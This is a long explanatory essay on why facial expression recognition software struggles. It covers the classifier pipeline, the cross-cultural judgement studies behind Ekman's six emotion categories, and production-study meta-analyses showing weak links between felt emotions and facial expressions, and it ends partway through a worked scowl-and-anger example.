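# Why software that sorts facial expressions into emotion categories struggles

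## What facial expression software does and what it assumes

Facial expression recognition (FER) software takes an image or video of a face and outputs a label or a score for its expression. Most systems use a list of six emotion words (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), usually with "neutral" added and sometimes "contempt". The list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues, who held that people everywhere recognise these six emotions in the face. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists driver monitoring, health care, teaching, advertising, surveillance and lie detection among the uses of FER.

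An experiment with mock job interviews shows how much such a label can differ from what a person feels. In *Modeling the 'Kiss my Ass'-Smile*, Hladký, Cang and colleagues (2024) had 30 psychology students take part in an online interview with an animated interviewer. A hidden experimenter triggered the interviewer's scripted lines, three of which were insults: the student's outfit did not suit them, their answer was the same as everybody else's, and a later answer was "not very impressive". The students smiled 199 times during these moments. Afterwards the experimenter replayed the video with each student, stopped it at every smile and asked why they had smiled. One student answered, "I smiled because I was embarrassed".

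A standard classifier has no category for embarrassment. Its training data pair smiles with the word "happy", so it would probably label that student's face "happy". Hladký and colleagues did not run a commercial product on their recordings, so this is an inference from how such products work. It is a fairly safe inference, because Hladký, Schneeberger and Gebhard (2021) had already observed in *Understanding Shame Signals* that most current approaches interpret smiles and laughter as enjoyment.

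### From the image to the word

A category classifier begins by finding the face. A detector scans the picture and draws a box around whatever it identifies as a face, and the software discards everything outside the box. Developers long relied on the Viola-Jones algorithm for this step because it is fast and robust. *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026) describes newer detectors such as RetinaFace, a neural network that finds the face and its main landmarks together. An error at this stage undermines every later step. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch shows a case from his own research in which the detector missed the person in the foreground and boxed a face of Abraham Lincoln. In another, it boxed the characters "0 1 0" on a Black participant's identity number.

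The program then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the crop until they are in roughly standard positions. This is meant to remove differences unrelated to expression, such as the size and tilt of the face, but it removes only some of them. Many detectors lose a face that turns more than ten or twenty degrees away from the camera, according to Gratch, and small changes in the pitch of the head alter the score that software gives to the same surprised expression. The software can therefore assign different emotions to the same expression depending on whether the camera is mounted above or below the monitor.

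Feature extraction turns the aligned crop, a grid of pixel values, into a shorter list of numbers that vary with the expression. Engineers once designed these features by hand, for instance by counting the edges that run in each direction in each patch of the image, but today a neural network learns them. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for still images, in which developers take a network already trained on a large collection of faces and train it further on faces with expression labels.

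The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each word on the list. Call the score for word k z_k. A function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of words, and the probabilities p_k are all positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word the dataset gives for each image. Each p_k therefore estimates how likely a face like this would be to have that label in the training data. In use, the program reports the word with the largest probability, sometimes with its probability.

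The documentation of *FER*, an open-source Python package, includes a sample result for one photograph, with seven scores that add up to 1.00. Surprise scores highest at 0.41, followed by sadness at 0.27 and happiness at 0.16, while neutral, fear, anger and disgust share the remaining 0.16. A separate function reduces the result to its top entry, here "surprise". An employer or a teacher who receives only that word cannot tell that the other six categories together scored 0.59.

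Reporting all seven numbers would help when two words score almost equally, but not when a face fits none of the words, because softmax only compares the scores with one another. Suppose a classifier with three words gives raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very odd face that fits every word far worse might score −8, −9 and −10, but its probabilities would be the same, because subtracting the same amount from every score cancels out in the division. The system can therefore label the embarrassed student "happy" with high confidence even though it has no category for the student's state. "Neutral" doesn't fit either, since it describes a face at rest and the student's face was moving. A developer can add a rule that withholds the answer when the top probability is low, but this catches ties between the words on the list, and a face that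 fits them all badly need not produce a tie.

Tools differ in how many expression categories they use. The expression module of the popular toolkit *DeepFace* uses seven, while Hume AI's *Facial expression* documentation describes a product that scores 48, including admiration. The commercial toolkit described in *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022) detects individual facial movements, then combines them into scores for seven basic emotions and two other states, sentimentality and confusion. A longer list leaves fewer faces without a fitting label, but it does not settle what it means for a label to fit.

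### Three things a label can mean

Whether "happy" is the wrong label for the embarrassed student depends on what the software is supposed to recognize. "Recognition" can mean identifying at least three things: which muscles moved, what viewers would call the expression, or what the person felt. Each has its own ground truth, the correct answer used to score the system.

Muscle movement is the most tractable part of the problem. Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual from 1978, divides visible facial movement into numbered action units (AUs). AU4 lowers the brows, AU6 raises the cheeks, and AU12 pulls up the lip corners, which every smile requires. The manual doesn't assign emotions to these movements. Coders train for many weeks to score the units from video, and their agreed scores serve as ground truth for software that detects them. Electromyography measures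 muscle activity more directly, using electrodes on the skin, and can detect contractions too slight to see. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces and emotion, found only 123 published articles that used it. Nearly all of them measured between one and six muscles, and none recorded natural movement outside the laboratory, because few people tolerate many electrodes on the face.

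Most datasets can show which emotion viewers would say a face expresses, which depends on the viewers as much as on the face. The ground truth for scoring a system is the pattern of answers from a particular group of people, given the material they looked at and the words they could use. Georgiou and colleagues note that annotators label the main benchmarks according to the behaviour on display, and that they disagree when a face is ambiguous. The creators of JAFFE, an early set of photographs in which Japanese women pose expressions, were explicit about the limits of their labels. When critics said the dataset treated emotions as visible things, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) replied that the study had modelled observers' ratings, "not felt emotion". It added that users who had not read the documentation might well assume otherwise.

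Researchers have no comparable standard for the feeling itself. Hladký and colleagues relied on psychology students' accounts of their own feelings, and chose these students partly because they expected them to be better than average at examining their inner states. They also concede that people may lose access to unpleasant emotions by regulating them. Barrett and colleagues ask for evidence beyond self-report. They accept a facial configuration as a valid sign of an emotion only if it occurs together with other measures of that emotion, preferably ones that don't depend on anyone's judgement, and they report that studies almost never test this.

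For the embarrassed smile, a coder would record AU12, a viewer watching without sound might well say "happy", and the student said "embarrassed". A system that always matched the viewer would score perfectly on an ordinary benchmark, even though it would be wrong about the student.

Researchers have tried to separate these questions by using different terms. Georgiou and colleagues use "facial expression recognition" for the displayed expression and "facial affect recognition" for inferring the hidden state. Marketing has blurred the distinction more. Gratch quotes the company Affectiva's claim to tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel", but points out that, according to the company's own documentation, the algorithm imitates what outside observers with no knowledge of the situation would say the face shows. Wu and colleagues' toolkit, from November 2026, makes the distinction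 for personality but not for other traits. It has separate outputs for apparent personality, as observers perceive it, and real personality. Its pain output also predicts what observers perceive, but is listed under the person's psychological states.

Some systems replace emotion categories with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to activated, and software usually expresses each as a number between −1 and 1. These scales avoid the limits of a fixed list because every state has some position on them. But if annotators rate the pleasantness of a stranger's face from a photograph, the software still learns to predict the annotators' ratings rather than the person's own.

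### Where the faces come from

The origin of the training images matters for the same reason. A posed expression is one that somebody makes on request, for a camera or in acting, so its label may only record the instruction. Gratch cites a product, Emoreader, whose training database holds 72,800 faces from 3,092 actors, and notes that an actor's feelings need not have any connection with the label. A spontaneous expression arises without instruction, in a laboratory or in daily life. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) name the fall in performance from posed to spontaneous expressions as one of the main problems in evaluating these algorithms.

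An "in-the-wild" dataset contains images from the web, films or television instead of a studio, so the faces in it can be at odd angles, poorly lit, blurred by motion or partly covered by a hand. The term covers posed expressions as well as spontaneous ones, so it includes film stills and most holiday snapshots even though the people in them are posing.

### When a face is evidence of a feeling

Inferring happiness from a smile means reasoning backwards from a visible effect to a hidden cause. Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference and set out what would justify it. They test the link between each emotion and its canonical expression in several ways. The canonical expression is the facial configuration that researchers have assigned to the emotion, such as a scowl for anger.

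Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the matching facial expression, such as the proportion of angry people who scowl. Specificity is how far the expression is limited to that emotion. If people also scowl when they concentrate or have indigestion, a scowl is a poor sign of anger, however often angry people scowl. Generalisability is how far both results hold across people, cultures and situations, and in particular whether laboratory findings hold in ordinary life and findings from rich Western countries hold in small, remote communities. On a scale that Barrett and colleagues adapt from earlier work, rates of 70 to 90 per cent are strong evidence for the link between face and emotion, 40 to 69 per cent moderate and 20 to 39 per cent weak.

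Experiments usually compare these rates with chance, which is a weak test. A person who scowls in a quarter of their angry moments may do so more often than chance would predict, but a system that relies on scowls will still miss the other three quarters.

Even strong rates can mislead, because the reverse inference also depends on the base rate, the share of people who are in the state to begin with. Imagine 1,000 people at work, of whom 50 are angry. Let reliability be 70 per cent and specificity 90 per cent, so that both fall in the strong band. Then 35 of the angry people scowl. So do 95 of the 950 who are not angry. Of the 130 scowling faces only 35, or 27 per cent, belong to angry people, and a flawless scowl detector that reported "angry" each time would be wrong in almost three cases out of four. In general, with reliability r, specificity s and base rate b, the share of scowling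 people who are angry is

r·b / (r·b + (1 − s)·(1 − b))

If half of the 1,000 had been angry, the same rates would have given 88 per cent. Many experiments resemble this case because the researchers set out to make a large part of the sample angry. Offices and classrooms are presumably closer to the first case.

### What the main theories predict

Theories of emotion disagree about how high reliability and specificity should be. Basic emotion theory, which Ekman founded and Dacher Keltner and others have developed, holds that a small number of emotions are products of evolution. Each has its own function, bodily pattern and signal, and people across cultures share the signal. In *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) report a consensus among theorists on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. The five do not include surprise, which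 nearly every classifier can output.

On this view, the expressions of an emotion vary around a prototype. For anger, the prototype is a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tight lips, though a particular expression may lack one of these elements or include another. Larger departures, such as a smile in anger, come from processes outside the emotion: deliberate suppression, cultural "dialects" of expression, or display rules, which are social norms about who may show what to whom. The theory therefore predicts that canonical expressions should accompany their emotions at rates well above chance in every culture, and that exceptions should have identifiable causes. It does not predict a perfect match. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion.

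The prototypes have shifted over time. A 1983 Ekman paper lists AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23 for anger, while a list that Keltner and colleagues published in 2019 gives 4, 5, 17, 23 and 24. The newer work also proposes distinct expressions for some twenty states, including embarrassment, which it describes as narrowed eyelids, a controlled smile and the head turned away and down. A basic emotion theorist could look at the interview recordings and blame the software's short list for leaving out embarrassment, which the theory now includes.

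Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from the brain's task of regulating the body. The brain uses concepts formed from past experience to make sense of bodily sensations and the surrounding situation, and an instance of anger is one result. On this view, "anger" names a varied collection of events with no facial expression common to all of them. Somebody who gets angry in order to overcome an obstacle may scowl, smile or keep a stony face, depending on what helps in that situation. The theory therefore accounts for variation without display rules. It predicts that any fixed facial configuration will have low reliability and specificity, and that regularities will appear only when the person, the culture and the circumstances are taken into account.

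Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli hold the behavioural ecology view, in which a facial display is a tool for influencing other people and reflects the displayer's aims towards them. Gratch, summarising this work, reports that people make fewer and weaker expressions when they are alone, while their reported feelings change much less. This is a problem for the idea that display rules mainly hold back an expression that would otherwise appear, because a person alone has nobody to hide it from. For the interview smiles, a behavioural ecologist would ask what each student wanted from the interviewer. One student said they smiled because they wanted to avoid confrontation and get the job.

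In 2025, researchers debated in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* whether basic emotion theory and constructed emotion theory are compatible. Van Heijst and colleagues sorted the research on each theory by the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about a trait: how it works, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. They found that the two camps largely agree that emotions help an animal respond well in a given situation. They concluded that basic emotion theory explains emotion and constructed emotion theory explains feeling, so the two might supplement each other even though they look irreconcilable.

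Barrett and fifteen co-authors rejected the offer in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025). They replied that the split between objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two approaches are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they rest on different assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

Buyers of facial expression software don't need to wait for the dispute over basic emotion theory to be settled. Barrett is a party to that dispute, but in the 2019 review she led, she and her colleagues set it aside and asked only whether the link between face and emotion is regular and distinctive enough for practical use. Neither side expects a one-to-one match, so the question is how close the match is, which can be measured. Much of the existing evidence is poorly suited to answering it. Van Heijst and colleagues, who are sympathetic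 to basic emotion theory, acknowledge that research on universal expressions relies mostly on posed or acted faces.

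## Experiments in which people label posed faces

Most research on universal expressions uses judgement studies. Researchers show people in different countries the same photographs, usually of posed faces, ask which emotion each face shows and compare the answers. The six emotion words on a typical classifier's list come from these experiments.

### Where the six words come from

In an early version of these experiments, for his 1872 book on expression, Charles Darwin sent 16 questions to Englishmen in eight parts of the world, who replied that people there made the same expressions as people in England. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, finds this evidence unacceptable by modern standards, partly because Darwin questioned Englishmen instead of local people and often built the answer into the question. For example, Darwin asked whether people express astonishment by opening the eyes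 and mouth wide and raising the eyebrows.

In the 1960s Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen used photographs of actors who had posed emotions for the theorist Silvan Tomkins. Earlier researchers had used every pose an actor produced, but Ekman's team kept only the pictures in which the facial movements matched a configuration they had specified in advance. Carroll Izard, whom Tomkins also advised, showed many photographs to American students and kept only the ones they agreed about. Both procedures removed ambiguous faces before anyone abroad saw a picture, so the agreement rates apply to unusually clear poses.

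Observers then chose one word for each face from a translated list of six to ten. Ekman later compiled the results for 31 groups in 21 literate countries, ten of them outside the West. A majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the other six cases, the expected word was still the most common answer. He limited the tally to these six emotions because every experiment included them.

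Ekman later expanded his list of six emotions. In *A New Pan-Cultural Facial Expression of Emotion* (1986), Ekman and Friesen added contempt after people in ten cultures agreed on a face for it about as well as they had for the other six. By 1999, Ekman listed 15 emotions that he believed had a distinctive expression in the face or voice.

The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* gives the levels of agreement in a 1987 study by Ekman and colleagues in ten cultures. Participants chose one of seven words for each of 18 photographs of white men and women. Agreement on happiness ranged from 69 per cent in Sumatra to 98 per cent in Scotland, and agreement on disgust from 60 per cent in Japan to 89 per cent in Italy. Guessing would have produced about 14 per cent. In a second task, participants rated how strongly each of the seven emotions appeared in each face,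 and the expected emotion got the highest rating. This is good evidence that the agreement among literate populations did not depend entirely on having to choose a single word.

### The Fore experiments

People in all these countries could have learned the expressions from films and magazines, or from one another. To rule this out, Ekman's team went to the Fore of Papua New Guinea. By Ekman's account, most of the people he studied there had met few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph or a film.

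The team's 1969 study in *Science* compared the Sadong of Borneo and the Fore with people in the United States, Brazil and Japan. The figures below, from the textbook chapter, are the percentages of observers who chose the expected word. Some of the Fore answered in Pidgin and others in their own language.

| Expected word | United States | Japan | Fore (Pidgin) | Fore (own language) | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
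| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | not in the top two |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | not the top answer | 52 |

The smile was the only face that observers in Borneo and New Guinea labeled as expected about as often as observers in the United States did. For the other faces, the expected word was usually the most common answer, but often fewer than half of the observers chose it. The Sadong most often called the disgust face sad (26 per cent) or happy (23 per cent). The Fore mostly confused one unpleasant emotion with another. Of those who answered in Pidgin, 31 per cent called the fear face angry and 22 per cent called the anger face afraid. Of those who answered in their own language, 56 per cent called the sad face angry.

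Ekman then changed the method, because the Fore had no written language and he thought it tedious for people to hear a list of words repeatedly. He borrowed a procedure that the psychologist John Dashiell had used in 1927 with children too young to read. A translator read a short story aloud, and the participant pointed to the photograph that matched it. To write stories that made sense locally, Ekman first asked Fore people what might have happened to the person in each photograph, and used the most common themes.

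Ekman and Friesen published the results in 1971. Adults chose among three photographs, so they would have been right a third of the time by guessing. They picked the expected face for the happiness story in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the other two pictures, and for the anger story in 82 to 87 per cent. Children, who chose between two photographs, were right in 76 to 100 per cent of cases.

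Fear was the exception. Adults chose the fearful face 64 to 87 per cent of the time when the alternatives did not include a surprised face, but 52, 48 and 28 per cent of the time in the three comparisons that did. The last figure is below the rate for guessing. Adults confused fear and surprise mainly in one direction, since 71 per cent of those who heard the surprise story picked the surprised face over a fearful and a disgusted one.

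The stories also made the task easier, because most of them named the emotion. The sadness story was about someone whose child had died and who "feels very sad", and the anger story began "He is angry". One of the disgust stories had no emotion word and described a person looking at something that smelled bad. A participant could match that story to a wrinkled nose just by knowing how people react to a bad smell, without any idea of disgust as an emotion.

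### What a short list does to the answers

In a "forced choice" task, participants must pick one of the answers the researcher supplies. This makes answers easy to count, but it also raises agreement. Suppose ten people look at a scowling man, and some think he is concentrating, others that he is in pain or has the sun in his eyes. If the list offers only happy, sad, afraid, angry, disgusted and surprised, most of them will probably pick "angry". The results will then show strong agreement on a word that none of them had in mind. A "none of these" option would reveal the problem, but the classic studies did not offer one.

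People can also get answers right by elimination. Someone with seven faces and seven words can match the easy ones first and give the last word to the last face. According to the textbook chapter, students who do this exercise in class often identify disgust first and contempt last.

Observers can also score well by recognising something much broader than an emotion. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, give an example with the usual six words. An observer who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and highly activated will rule out happy, surprised and sad. A guess among afraid, angry and disgusted then succeeds one time in three instead of one in six, so the experimenter records recognition well above chance. "Happy" is the only clearly pleasant word on the list, so an observer who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will get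 every smile right. This may be why smiles score highest almost everywhere.

### Russell's critique and the replies

The psychologist James Russell gathered these objections in a 1994 review of the judgement studies. He argued that using forced choice, preselecting photographs of posed faces, and showing each participant the whole set of faces could all increase agreement. Many participants were also college students, whose textbooks might have taught them that expressions are universal. Russell accepted that faces and emotion words are probably associated, but thought the association was loose enough to fit several explanations besides universal signals.

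Ekman's first reply was that if the words on the list had no more to do with the faces than nonsense syllables such as "oto" and "nim", people would have disagreed about which to choose, both within and between countries, but they agreed. This argument rules out the possibility that faces and emotion words are unrelated, which Russell had not claimed. It does not show whether people chose "anger" because they thought the face meant anger or because they thought it meant something unpleasant and "anger" was the closest word.

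Ekman's second reply was stronger because it drew on studies that let people use their own words. Izard had done this in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and Jerry Boucher and Gerald Carlson with Americans, Malaysians and the Temuan, an aboriginal group in Malaysia. The words people offered were close to those on the lists. Ekman also cited one of Russell's own experiments as support. Russell and two colleagues had asked Canadians, Greeks and Japanese to name the emotion in photographs from Ekman and Friesen's set. Across six emotions and three groups, the most common answer matched the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the fear face, which the Japanese most often called "surprise".

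These results show that the agreement among literate people is not just a product of the list. But the most common answer may come from a minority, so 17 out of 18 is weak evidence of how many individuals agreed. Researchers also have to decide which free answers count as "anger", and Ekman concedes that neither Izard nor Boucher and Carlson gave much information about how they did this.

Sorenson, who had been on the first expedition to the Fore, later wrote that conversation between translators and participants may have influenced the answers, and Russell took up the point. Ekman replied that Sorenson had not been present for the 1971 study, in which the team took precautions against influencing participants. He added that the anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had set out to prove him wrong among the Dani of West Irian and got nearly identical results. The Dani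 study is good evidence against the charge that the experimenters' expectations produced the findings, but it doesn't address the objection about method, because Heider used Ekman's procedure.

According to *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014), Izard held that people recognise emotions in faces before language comes into play and that words only report what they have already perceived. If he was right, poor scores in New Guinea might reflect poor translation, and people should be able to group the faces correctly without hearing any emotion words. Nobody had yet tested the prediction about grouping in a remote society.

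By 1995 the two sides had some common ground, which Russell, in *Facial expressions of emotion*, called "minimal universality", the idea that people everywhere can infer something about others from their faces. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady supported at least that much in 2002 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They found that people recognized emotions above chance across cultures, and more accurately when the viewer and the person in the picture shared a national or ethnic group. They could not work out how much forced choice had contributed to these results because almost every study had used it, as Gendron and colleagues point out.

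### Sorting faces without words

Gendron and colleagues ran a sorting experiment with the Himba, who herd goats and cattle in north-western Namibia. They recruited 65 Himba, 54 of whom they included in the analysis, and 68 people at the Boston Museum of Science. Each participant received 36 photographs of six African American men and women posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same emotion. The other half did the same, but the experimenters told them the six category names in their own language beforehand and kept repeating the names as they sorted.

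In the free sort, the Americans made separate groups of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones, so even they did not produce all six categories without help. The Himba grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but did not separate scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling. When describing their piles, Himba participants used an average of 0.8 emotion words and 2.4 descriptions of actions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something", while Americans used 4.5 emotion words and 0.8 descriptions of actions.

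Hearing the words led the Americans to sort the faces into piles that matched the six categories, but the Himba still had only two clean groups, the smiling and the wide-eyed faces. Gendron and colleagues conclude that emotion words help to create the "universal" pattern. Their evidence for a difference between cultures is stronger than their evidence for the effect of words. The Americans scored clearly higher than the Himba, 67 per cent to 50 per cent, on how consistently they kept faces of one category together. Hearing the words raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

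The two groups that the Himba did form give Izard's view some support. But the smiles were the only pleasant faces in the set and the fearful faces were the most activated, so the Himba may have been sorting by pleasantness and activation rather than by emotion. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this without other pleasant faces and some surprised ones.

### The gasping face

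Carlos Crivelli and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo avoided using translators by learning the local languages and living in the communities they studied, in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and on Matemo Island in Mozambique. They tested children and adolescents, who had less contact with outsiders than adults did. Each participant saw six faces and pointed to the person who felt a given emotion. The researchers left out surprise because they found no equivalent word in the Trobriand language.

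Spanish children of similar ages, the comparison group, chose the expected face in 83 to 100 per cent of trials. For happiness, the 68 Trobrianders did so in 58 per cent of trials and the 36 participants on Matemo in 56 per cent. For the other four emotions, the rate ranged from 7 to 46 per cent in the Trobriands and from 22 to 53 per cent on Matemo. Guessing among six faces would give 17 per cent. Crivelli and colleagues compare such figures with the 70 to 90 per cent that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner proposed in 1999 as the range to expect if recognition is universal.

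Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) reported a second Trobriand project in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*. They showed 72 young people an array of faces and asked half of them to point to the person who felt an emotion, such as anger, and the other half to point to the person with a social motive, such as making a threat. This time participants could say they didn't know, or pick a card that meant the right face was not there. For anger, 56 per cent chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western viewers call afraid, and 69 per cent chose it for threat. Only 6 per cent chose the scowl for either.

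The team repeated the test with 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish ones, using a different poser and a story in place of emotion words. The participants chose which of four faces belonged to the person about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent picked the gasping face and 16 per cent the scowl. The Spaniards picked the scowl most often, at 47 per cent. A classifier that followed the usual list would label the gasping face "fear", although most of the Trobrianders saw it as threatening.

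The team acknowledge that they used a few still photographs of white people, and that adults might have answered differently from adolescents. Fear and anger are also both unpleasant and highly activated, which could make them easy to confuse. But simple confusion would have spread the answers between the gasp and the scowl, whereas the Trobrianders strongly preferred the gasp in two samples and with two methods.

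Defenders of universality were not persuaded. In a magazine article, Suttie (2017) quotes the psychologist Jessica Tracy, who points to "tons and tons of studies" in many cultural groups with results similar to Ekman's. Tracy's own work in Burkina Faso found 47.5 per cent agreement overall, well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, though the rates were 84 per cent for happiness, 33 for anger and 30 for fear. The psychologist Disa Sauter told Suttie that Crivelli's findings might not be consistent with one another. Her concern is reasonable, since 58 per cent of Trobrianders matched the smile to happiness in one study and all of them did in the other. Small samples and changes in procedure clearly affect the results, so single percentages from such work deserve caution.

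More than one team has found this broader pattern. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two further studies, with semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, that also found little evidence of universal emotion perception. The Hadza are an especially relevant test because basic emotion theorists hold that expressions evolved to help hunting and gathering ancestors survive. But the researchers behind the newer work have theoretical commitments too. Barrett is a co-author of the Himba study and Russell of both Trobriand studies. Their view was a minority one in 2014, when a survey found that a large majority of emotion researchers accepted universal expressions.

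### From a pose to a feeling

The anthropologist Margaret Mead also objected in 1975 that even if posed expressions are universal, spontaneous ones may not be. Ekman thought it illogical to suppose people could readily interpret poses they had never seen in real life. But people also understand gestures that seldom accompany the feelings they represent. Most viewers would understand that an actor twisting his fists against his eyes is meant to be crying, though few people cry that way. An exaggerated scowl could be a similar convention, widely understood but not very common in real life.

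Ekman also reversed the experiment. He filmed some of the Fore showing what their face would look like if they were the person in one of the stories, then played the films to Americans. The Americans identified the emotions, except that they could not tell fear from surprise. This is strong evidence that the two groups share ideas about what an emotional face looks like, although the people in the films were still posing.

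One judgement study did use spontaneous faces. Students in Tokyo and California watched a neutral travelogue and stressful films of surgery and accidents while a hidden camera recorded them. Observers in both countries then guessed from the recordings which kind of film each student was watching. The two sets of observers gave very similar answers, whichever country the student came from. Ekman calls this very strong evidence for universality. But the observers only had to tell stressful films from neutral ones, so, as he also notes, the result would have been the same if all the Japanese students had shown disgust and all the Americans sadness.

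Experiments in which people match words to posed faces cannot show how often angry people scowl, the reliability figure needed to infer anger from a scowl. The actors in the photographs were not angry, and, as Ekman acknowledges, these judgement studies examined only the message that viewers took from the face. The laboratory datasets that developers built from posed faces have the same gap.

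## Studies that compare what people feel with what their faces do

To learn how often angry people scowl, researchers have to record angry people's faces. Psychologists call this a production study because it examines the expressions people produce, not how viewers label them. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* that developers of several recognition tools have taken the link between feeling and face for granted, while researchers still debate it.

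Expressions that people make on request are no substitute for spontaneous ones. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) cites neurological evidence that the two depend on partly separate systems. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but do not smile at a pleasant event, and others have the reverse problem. Most people use both systems together, so their everyday expressions seldom reflect emotion alone.

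### How a production study works

The researcher first tries to cause an emotion, usually with a film clip, a photograph or a short description of an event, though some researchers ask people to relive an event from their own past. A camera records the face, and participants rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions. Trained coders then score the action units in the recording. Finally, the researcher counts how often the canonical expression appeared when people reported the emotion, or calculates whether stronger feelings went with stronger expressions. *From seeing to showing* describes a classic experiment in which the psychologist Carney Landis used music, odours and electric shocks, and found that people's faces varied a great deal from one person to the next.

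The difficult step in these studies is establishing what the person felt. According to Barrett and colleagues, no physical measurement can do this. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same. Some researchers assume that a film made every viewer feel the intended emotion, but people react differently to the same film. Most researchers therefore rely on self-report, so their studies measure how well people's facial movements match the feelings they report.

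### The 2021 meta-analysis and the reply to it

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, combined the results of production studies on the six basic categories. They ran the analysis in three ways, using a random-effects model, which estimates an average while allowing the true figure to differ between groups of participants.

| Studies included | What the figure measures | Average |
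|---|---|---|
| Those that scored full expressions with FACS | How often the whole canonical expression appeared with the emotion | .13 |
| Those that scored full or partial expressions, with FACS or another system | How often all or part of it appeared with the emotion | .23 |
| Those that measured intensity | Correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression | .30 |

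On the scale that Barrett and colleagues use, a rate of .23 is weak evidence of reliability and .13 is too low to count even as weak. The rates differ largely because .13 counts only full expressions, while .23 also counts partial ones. Ekman's 1983 list for anger has four action units, so someone who only lowers their brows does not show the full expression. Counting partial expressions probably lowers specificity, though, since people also lower their brows when they concentrate or face the sun.

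A correlation of zero means no relationship, and one means a perfect match. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. At .30 that share is 9 per cent, so 91 per cent of the variation in how strongly people moved their faces was unrelated to how strongly they said they felt.

The link between feeling an emotion and making the expected face was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. An earlier version of the analysis, which covered 4,487 participants in 76 studies, found that the proportion of people who made the expected face ranged from .11 to .35 across emotions, and correlations ranged from .06 to .45. The order is nearly reversed when people pose. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which students from several countries made the face they thought they would make for each emotion. Their poses matched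 the canonical expressions moderately or strongly for surprise, anger and fear, but weakly for disgust and sadness. A classifier that learns "surprise" from poses therefore learns a face that surprised people seldom make.

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. (Tracy had defended the cross-cultural evidence against Crivelli's findings.) The three researchers calculated that the association was up to 50 per cent larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

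Witkower and colleagues also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses excluded studies that follow the same person through several emotional moments. These studies avoid a problem with comparing different people, which is that some have livelier faces than others or give higher ratings to the same feeling. The main analysis of happiness also excluded studies of amusement. This matters because a review of laboratory experiments by Reisenzein (2013) found high agreement between smiling and amusement, but only low to moderate agreement between smiling and other positive emotions. Witkower and colleagues expect that a more comprehensive set of studies would have produced even larger effects.

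Both objections are reasonable, and they point to cases where software might do better than the averages suggest. A system that labels a laughing person "happy" has made no serious mistake, and one that compares a person's face with the same face an hour earlier has more information than one that sees a stranger once. But the comparison with other effects in social psychology doesn't answer the question a buyer of the software would ask. Social psychologists mostly want to know whether two things are related across a group, and a correlation of .30 is good evidence that they are. Dawel and colleagues, reviewing the debate, accept that some expressions accompany particular emotions more often than chance would predict, but still call the relationship weak and variable.

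### What a correlation of .30 means for one face

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose researchers make 100 people angry, leave another 100 calm, and count the scowls in each group.

| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowls | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Does not scowl | 70 | 93 | 163 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

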